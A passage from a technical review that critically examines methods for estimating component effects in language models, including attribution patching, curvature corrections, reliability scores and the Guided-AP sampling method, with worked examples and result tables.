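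Zhang and Wang report that this gives 97% of the full correction's gain with 28% of the computation. The 28% can't include calculating an exact score for every component, because the score already contains the correction. Once a researcher has δᵀHδ for a component, adding half of it to the estimate takes almost no further computation.

Their timing estimate for circuit edges in GPT-2 Small leaves out the time needed to decide which edges to flag. Plain edge attribution patching took 1.6 seconds and the full correction took 5.8. With 7% of the edges flagged, they estimate that the selective version would take about 1.9 seconds, which is 1.6 plus 7% of the 4.2-second difference. The workflow makes more sense if flagged components receive something that takes more compute, such as a correction in several steps or an exact measurement.

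The gain also depends on the threshold and how the study measures error. At a threshold of 0.3, selective correction lowered the median error by 10% on Pythia-410M, 24% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% on Gemma-2-2B. Correcting every attention head lowered the median error by 72% to 90%. Selective correction flagged only 7% to 19% of components, and correcting so few has little effect on a median. It could still remove most of the total error if a few components account for it.

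### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. Its Spearman correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. Its AUROC for detecting estimates with an error above 50% was 0.70, so a bad estimate had a higher score than an acceptable one 70% of the time.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. Those included 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad and that the score flagged about 31% of the acceptable ones. The score is useful for narrowing a search, since flagging 40% of components at random would find only 40% of the bad estimates.

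The score is less useful for deciding which flagged component to check first. Because recall at the threshold is so high, the overall AUROC can be as low as 0.70 only if the score orders the flagged components badly. When one flagged component has a bad estimate and another has an acceptable one, the bad one has the higher score at most about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

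Zhang and Wang also report higher AUROCs, above 0.97, within quartiles of components grouped by the size of the activation difference and by the size of the exact effect. Comparing similar components is an easier test, because a score of 0.5 can indicate a bad estimate in one group and be normal in another. If the bad estimates were spread evenly over four groups, only a quarter of the comparisons in the pooled test would be within a group. With an AUROC of 0.97 for those comparisons and 0.61 for the rest, the pooled AUROC would be 0.70.

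The pooled figure is the better guide to how the proposed workflow would perform, because that workflow applies one threshold to every component. A researcher could set a separate threshold for each quartile of activation difference, since both activations are known in advance. But sorting components by exact effect requires the measurements that the score is supposed to replace.

### What the correction achieves

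A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps and calculates the slope and curvature afresh at the start of each one:

Δ̂ = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²)]

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k. With K steps, the upper bound on the remainder falls to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps make it 25 times smaller. The table gives the top-5 relative error for attention heads in eight of the fourteen model-task pairs.

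| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
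| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works best on IOI, where five steps removed about 80% of the error in three of the five models. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubled the error and five steps left it only slightly below the uncorrected level.

Zhang and Wang write that one step lowers the top-5 relative error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but their table shows much smaller reductions in most cases. One step lowered this error by 4% to 62% in twelve of the fourteen model-task pairs. It raised the error for Pythia-410M on IOI and lowered it by 92% for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, though the tokenizer makes that task doubtful. The 72% to 90% range instead matches the reduction in median error over all heads.

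The text and table are also inconsistent about integrated gradients, here applied to one head at a time. In the text, the method's lowest error for Pythia-410M on IOI is 18.77%, higher than the 17.57% from combining several multi-step corrections. In the table, its error with ten points is 17.26%.

The results by component type are closer to what the expansion predicts. In Pythia-410M, one step cut the median error from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons before the activation function and from 45.4% to 13.6% for the residual stream, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% for neurons after the activation function. In factual prompts with one landmark swapped for another, the correction also lowered the mean absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

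More accurate estimates sometimes improved the shortlist only slightly. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one step raised the top-20 overlap from 95% to 100% by moving head L4H11 from 27th to 12th. On greater-than in the same model, five steps raised the top-5 overlap from 70% to 83% but raised the top-20 overlap only from 49% to 54%.

### Errors that curvature does not explain

The factual completion results are puzzling because using five steps lowered the error by only 6% to 23% across the five models. Integrated gradients had almost the same error, differing by half a percentage point or less in the three models where both methods ran.

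Both methods add up slopes along the path from one activation to the other. For any smooth score, this sum approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, so the two methods shouldn't converge to the same wrong answer. They may have done so because the score changes abruptly between the sampled points, or because the gradient calculation and the exact patch measured slightly different interventions, for example at different token positions.

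Such a mismatch would mean that much of the error on factual completion comes from the comparison rather than from attribution patching's straight-line approximation. It probably didn't affect every head, since one step cut the median head's error in Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.8%. The test that distinguishes faulty code from curvature, moving activations by 1% of the full distance, would help decide between the explanations if applied to the most important heads.

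### The sigmoid again

The sigmoid example shows why a single correction can fail even when the reliability score works. The activation moves between 6 and −1.

| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate | Reliability score | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −1 | −0.729 | −0.017 | 3.5 | −0.077 | −0.755 |
| −1 to 6 | +0.729 | +1.376 | 1.6 | +3.602 | +0.762 |

Both scores are far above 0.3, so the workflow flags both estimates. At the starting value of 6, the second derivative is only −0.0025, so the correction is ½ × (−0.0025) × 7², or −0.060. That moves the estimate from −0.017 to −0.077, about a tenth of the exact effect. A researcher who ranked components by the corrected estimate could still miss this one.

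At −1, the curve is getting steeper. The correction extrapolates this steepening all the way to 6, but the curve levels off before then, so the corrected estimate is nearly five times the exact effect. A similar overshoot would explain the single-step failure on Pythia-410M. Taking five steps brings both estimates within 5% of the exact effect because each step uses the curve's shape at the point where it starts.

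A gradient taken halfway along the path also gives a better estimate than the single correction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that using this midpoint gradient cancels the second-order error without any second derivatives. The midpoint here is 2.5, where the slope is 0.070, so the estimate has a magnitude of 0.49 in both directions. This is a third too small, but much closer than the single correction's estimates of −0.077 and 3.602.

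Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements also support the expansion itself. They patched the last residual stream state before the output and ran each prompt pair in both directions. Averaging the two starting-point estimates amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path. According to the expansion, this average and the halfway estimate should err in opposite directions for moderate patches, and they did in 880 of 882 cases. This is a favourable setting, though, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow the patch.

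### Why one product cannot serve every component

Correcting one component's estimate separately takes one forward pass and two backward passes, which together use at least as much compute as five forward passes. Measuring the component's exact effect with activation patching takes one forward pass, so the correction saves compute only if a single Hessian-vector product can correct the estimates for many components.

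Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation of this kind, which processes all components together and then extracts each one's share. But the share for component i also includes its interactions with every other component j:

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ (for all j other than i)

Only the first part belongs in the correction, because activation patching changes component i alone. For example, when both inputs to the OR gate a + b − ab go from 1 to 0, the exact effect of changing either one alone is zero. The output is linear in each input, so it has no curvature to correct for, and computing the correction separately for each input correctly leaves both estimates at zero. The shared calculation gives each input −0.5, its part of their interaction.

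These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, combining each head's interactions as the square root of their summed squares. The median ratio of combined interactions to own curvature was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77 with all 1,152. Positive and negative interactions may partly cancel in a shared product, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel completely.

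It isn't clear which calculation produced the results for attention heads. The formulas and the guarantee use each component's own curvature, but the time of 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components is consistent with computing one product shared by all of them. For the circuit benchmark, Zhang and Wang state that they corrected each edge in isolation.

Zhang and colleagues timed separate corrections on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B (14,336 per layer). The table gives their IOI results, with the remaining error as a share of the total size of the effects.

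| Procedure | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 0.3 | 1.474% |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 2.6 | 1.292% |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 18.7 | 1.321% |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 169.2 | 1.313% |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 125.2 | 0% |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. Even the one-step correction took seven times as long as exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates, and it left a slightly larger error. The researchers chose the neurons by the size of their estimates, not by reliability score, so this comparison doesn't show whether flagging helps. But choosing different neurons wouldn't make each correction much faster. When flagged components are treated one at a time, measuring them exactly is faster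 and more accurate than correcting their estimates.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and Wang prove a limit on the total error of the workflow. With threshold τ, the sum of the exact effects and the sum of the final estimates differ by at most

τ × (sum of |Δ̂ᵢ| over unflagged components) + ⅙ × (sum of Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖³ over all components)

The first part covers the second-order errors that the workflow leaves uncorrected, and the second part covers the remainders. Suppose 1,000 unflagged components have estimates with an average absolute value of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.3, the first part alone is 3, which could be larger than any single component's effect.

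The guarantee also concerns the sum of separately measured effects, which researchers rarely need because it does not equal the joint effect. A small error in the sum doesn't mean the individual estimates are accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

The same reasoning does limit the error for each component. For an unflagged one, the error is less than τ|Δ̂ᵢ| plus the limit on its own remainder. If remainders were always zero, this would rule out serious misses, because at a threshold of 0.3 no unflagged component's exact effect could be more than 1.3 times its estimate.

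The remainder can be large even when the reliability score is zero. Suppose the output score changes by 0.1t + t³ as the patch proceeds from t = 0 to t = 1. The slope at the start is 0.1 and the curvature there is zero, so the estimate is 0.1 and the reliability score is 0. The exact effect is 1.1, eleven times the estimate, but the workflow would not flag the error.

Bounding the remainder requires the smoothness constant L, which is unknown. Zhang and Wang estimated it from the Hessian at three points along each path. This method can miss higher curvature between those points, and it takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly. The resulting bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It was also loose, at a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

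A limit that fails in 5% to 18% of cases can't guarantee that a shortlist is complete, especially since the failures may include the components that attribution patching underestimates most. The random-group diagnostic is better for checking completeness because it uses measured changes in the output and needs no smoothness constant, although interactions can bias it.

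## Spending a limited number of exact measurements

For a single component, an exact measurement takes less computation than a curvature correction, so a researcher with limited time will usually spend it on exact measurements. Researchers normally measure the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that using a quarter of the measurements on a representative sample of components gives more accurate effect sizes in the same running time, but doesn't find more of the important components. The effect sizes are more accurate because the sample reveals an error that most of the unmeasured components share.

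### Measuring the largest estimates

In the standard practice, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, each measurement replaces one estimate with an exact effect and leaves the others unchanged. They add that a researcher who can tolerate both misses and false alarms may not need to verify at all.

*Characterize Then Distill* used this approach to study how a language model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each time the model chose the first letter of a code, the study estimated the effects of all 1,600 attention heads and then measured about 48 of them exactly. These were the 40 heads with the largest estimates for that choice and the 16 with the largest average estimates over earlier summaries, with some overlap. The second group reduces the risk of missing a head that usually matters but gets a low estimate on one choice. Over 2,064 choices, this took about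 99,000 exact measurements, compared with 3.3 million to measure every head.

The resulting list mixes exact effects with estimates, so an unmeasured head whose estimate is too high can outrank a measured head whose effect turned out to be small. The study therefore used the list only to choose groups of heads, then tested each group with exact interventions.

### Learning a shared error from a sample

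Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, starts from the observation that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. In their main tests, they made 256 exact measurements in each layer of MLP neurons:

1. Rank the neurons by absolute estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure eight random neurons from each group. These 64 neurons form the pilot sample.
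3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its exact effect, and take the median of the 64 differences.
4. Use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median to the estimate of every neuron that is still unmeasured.

A layer of 12 components and a budget of five measurements are enough to show how this works.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
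|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exact effect | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact minus estimate | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Standard verification measures components 1 to 5, and the errors of the other seven add up to 2.1. Suppose the Guided-AP pilot draws components 4, 7 and 9, one from each group of four. Their errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the median is 0.2. The two remaining measurements go to components 1 and 2. Adding 0.2 to the seven unmeasured estimates leaves a total error of 1.3, 38% lower than with standard verification. The estimate for component 3 gets worse because it was already too high.

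### When the sample is worth its cost

Zhang and colleagues prove that the reduction in total error is exactly

benefit of the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − loss from displaced verification

In the example, the best shift for the unmeasured components is 0.3, which would lower their total error from 2.3 to 1.0, a benefit of 1.3. Using 0.2 instead reduces that benefit by 0.3. The pilot also measured components 7 and 9, whose errors total 0.5, instead of components 3 and 5, whose errors total 0.7, which reduces the benefit by another 0.2. The net reduction in total error is 0.8, from 2.1 to 1.3.

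Both losses were small in the real tests. For factual completion on Gemma-2-9B, the best possible shift would have lowered the error by about 27 percentage points. Estimating the shift from 64 neurons reduced that gain by 0.8 points, and displaced verification reduced it by less than half a point.

A pilot sample of 64 is enough because the method needs only a rough median. The theory guarantees that the pilot median falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors at least 98.8% of the time, whether the layer has 14,000 or 25,000 neurons. A pilot of 32 did about as well, and on Gemma, drawing the pilot completely at random worked as well as sampling equally from the eight groups.

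Using the median matters more. With the same 64 measurements on Gemma, shifting by the mean error lowered the average error on IOI by only 5%, compared with 17% for the median. A few neurons with very large errors can pull the mean far from the typical error but barely affect the median.

### Results on single prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with standard verification at equal running time. They tested every neuron in three layers of each model and measured the average absolute error over the whole layer.

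| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% lower | 26% lower | 20% lower |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% lower | 12% lower | 11% lower |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% lower | 18% lower | 14% lower |

On Gemma, the error decreased for 96 to 98 of the 100 prompts in each task. The results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model, are less certain because only 10 of the 100 planned IOI prompts, 31 factual completion prompts and 40 agreement prompts had results for all three layers.

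These percentages are reductions in an already small error. On a subset of 30 factual prompts on Gemma, the summed errors of plain attribution patching were 1.8% of the summed effects. Standard verification lowered this to 1.7% and Guided-AP to 1.2%. On IOI, Guided-AP reached an error of 0.95% in 2.7 seconds per layer, which was more accurate and faster than any of the curvature corrections.

These errors are small enough for rounding to matter. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step but left the Guided-AP estimates unchanged. The reductions shrank to between 10% and 23% on Gemma, and to 4% for agreement on Qwen3-14B. When they also recalculated the pilot measurements, most of the gains returned, so the shared error is mostly real. The results may be sensitive to rounding because every exact effect on a prompt is calculated by subtracting the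 same unpatched score. Any rounding error in that score would shift all the exact effects by the same amount, and in the pilot this shift would look like an error in the estimates.

Running the same calculation twice can also give slightly different answers. In *Characterize Then Distill*, identical forward passes varied enough that the study could not distinguish a single head's effect below about 0.14 from zero. Measuring components with effects that small would have used up the limited number of exact measurements without showing which components matter.

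### Why the largest estimates are the wrong sample

Zhang and colleagues tested using the median of the 256 exact errors per layer that standard verification already produces as the shift, which requires no extra measurements. This raised the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was factual completion on Gemma, where the error fell by 3%. On Gemma the error rose by 93% for IOI and 80% for agreement, and for agreement on Qwen3-32B it nearly quadrupled.

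The 12-component example has the same problem. The errors of the five largest estimates are −2.0, −1.0, −0.4, +0.2 and +0.3, with a median of −0.4. The other seven estimates are all too low, and lowering them by another 0.4 raises their total error from 2.1 to 4.9.

Another control chose the shift without exact measurements. It shifted the estimates for unmeasured neurons so that their median was about zero, on the assumption that a typical neuron has no effect. On Gemma, this control did no better than standard verification on factual completion and slightly worse on the other two tasks. The improvement from Guided-AP therefore depends on measuring the errors of typical neurons.

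### How many measurements reach a target error

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the largest estimates in each Gemma layer a researcher would have to verify to reduce the relative error to 1% or 0.5%. The starting errors in this table come from the 30-prompt subset, and the counts come from all 100 prompts.

| Task | Error with no verification | Neurons to verify for 1% | Neurons to verify for 0.5% |
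|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.5% | 2,416 (17% of the layer) | 8,128 (57%) |
| Factual completion | 1.8% | 5,664 (40%) | 9,904 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.4% | 32 (0.2%) | 5,472 (38%) |

These counts show how concentrated the error is in the largest estimates. For agreement, verifying just 32 neurons removes about 29% of the error. For factual completion, verifying 40% of the neurons removes about 45% of the error. Verifying neurons at random would remove 40%, so the estimates barely help find the errors. IOI falls in between, where verifying 17% of the neurons removes about 32% of the error.

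Even for agreement, only the first few neurons have large errors. Most of the remaining error consists of thousands of small errors, so one shared shift can remove more of it than a few hundred extra measurements. Going from 1% to 0.5% means measuring another 5,440 neurons, or 38% of the layer, and removes about 36% of the original error.

Which method is faster therefore depends on the task. On IOI, Guided-AP used its 256 measurements to reach an error of 0.94% in 2.1 seconds per layer, while standard verification took 16.4 seconds to reach 1%. For agreement, verifying 32 neurons took 0.4 seconds and Guided-AP took 1.25, though Guided-AP reached a lower error of 0.71%. For factual completion, Guided-AP stopped at 1.20%, short of the 1% target. It did not reach 0.5% in any of the nine combinations of model and task. For factual completion on Qwen3-14B, plain attribution patching was already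 below 1%, so it needed no exact measurements.

### Learning from earlier prompts

A component's error may also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements over 50 prompts, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then tested what they had learned on 100 new prompts.

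A researcher can use these measurements to correct the estimated average effect of each measured head. The researcher averages the errors measured for a head and adds the result to its average estimate over the new prompts, with no further exact measurements. On factual completion, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. Only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B were measured and corrected, so those heads must have accounted for at least three quarters of the original error.

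The gradient estimates are still needed. Averaging the same 1,600 exact effects without combining them with gradient estimates from the new prompts gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction instead raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the measurements. They averaged each head's error only over prompts where its estimate was large, and its error on other prompts may differ. Suppose a head's estimate is large on only 10 of 50 prompts, and its error is −2 on those 10 and +0.1 on the other 40. Its average error is −0.32 over all 50 prompts but −2 over the measured ones. Correcting for −2 leaves an average error of 1.68, more than five times the size of the original.

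A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Consistent measured errors don't guarantee this. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the heads' errors on one half of the 50 prompts had a correlation of 0.69 with their errors on the other half, but both halves had the same bias towards large estimates, so comparing them could not reveal it. Measuring some heads on randomly chosen prompts would be a better check.

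The other use is to choose which heads to measure on each new prompt. This choice depends on the size of a head's errors, while correcting its average depends on their sign as well. If a head's errors are +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest, they cancel out and its average needs no correction, but the head is still well worth measuring on any one prompt.

At equal total compute, projected over 10,000 prompts, learned choices had mixed results. With 16 measurements per prompt, they lowered the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12%, but raised it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B and by 18% to 20% on factual completion in both models. On factual completion, the largest estimates already included the largest errors among the heads, so there was little left to learn. With 128 measurements per prompt, the change in error ranged from a 2% increase to a 12% reduction.

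Learning from earlier prompts is worthwhile only when many new prompts will be analyzed. In tests on 100 new prompts, spending the same time on standard verification worked better in every setting. Zhang and colleagues project from measured running times that the average correction, where it helped, would make up for the time spent learning it after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For learned choices with 16 measurements per prompt, the projected range is 1,900 to 24,000.

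### Lower error without fewer misses

None of these results shows that Guided-AP finds more of the important components. In the single-prompt tests on Gemma, both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. For average effects, the corrections were not shown to help find the top ten heads. Learned choices sometimes lowered recall, by 3 to 7 percentage points in some IOI tests with 16 measurements per prompt.

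Shifting all the unmeasured estimates by the same amount keeps them in the same order, so it could hardly have improved the ranking. The order by absolute size can change when some estimates are negative, but a typical shift is far too small to correct a serious underestimate. If a neuron has an exact effect of 2 and an estimate of 0.01, a shift of 0.001 makes no practical difference.

The pilot is also too small to rule out misses. Even if none of its 64 neurons has a large effect, more than 600 of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer could still have one, at 95% confidence.

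Guided-AP therefore has a different purpose from curvature flags, which use Zhang and Wang's reliability score, and from the random-group bound of Kramár and colleagues.

| Procedure | What the user learns | Computation after screening | What it can fail to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided-AP on one prompt | More accurate effect sizes for the unmeasured components as a group | 256 exact measurements per layer in the main tests | One component with an unusually large error |
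| Curvature flags | Which individual estimates look unreliable | A second-derivative calculation for each component, but no exact measurements | Errors that arise further along the path between the two activations |
| Random-group bound | An upper limit on the effect of any component left off the shortlist | Thousands of forward passes, each patching a random group | Effects masked by interactions between components |

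On IOI, a shortlist of 20 misses head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, and the three methods would treat this head differently. Guided-AP would shift the estimates for all unmeasured heads by the same amount, so L4H11 would stay behind the same ones. A curvature flag would have marked L4H11 for measurement, because its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. If interactions did not distort the result, the random-group bound would have stayed at or above the head's exact effect, which would have indicated that the shortlist might be missing something important.
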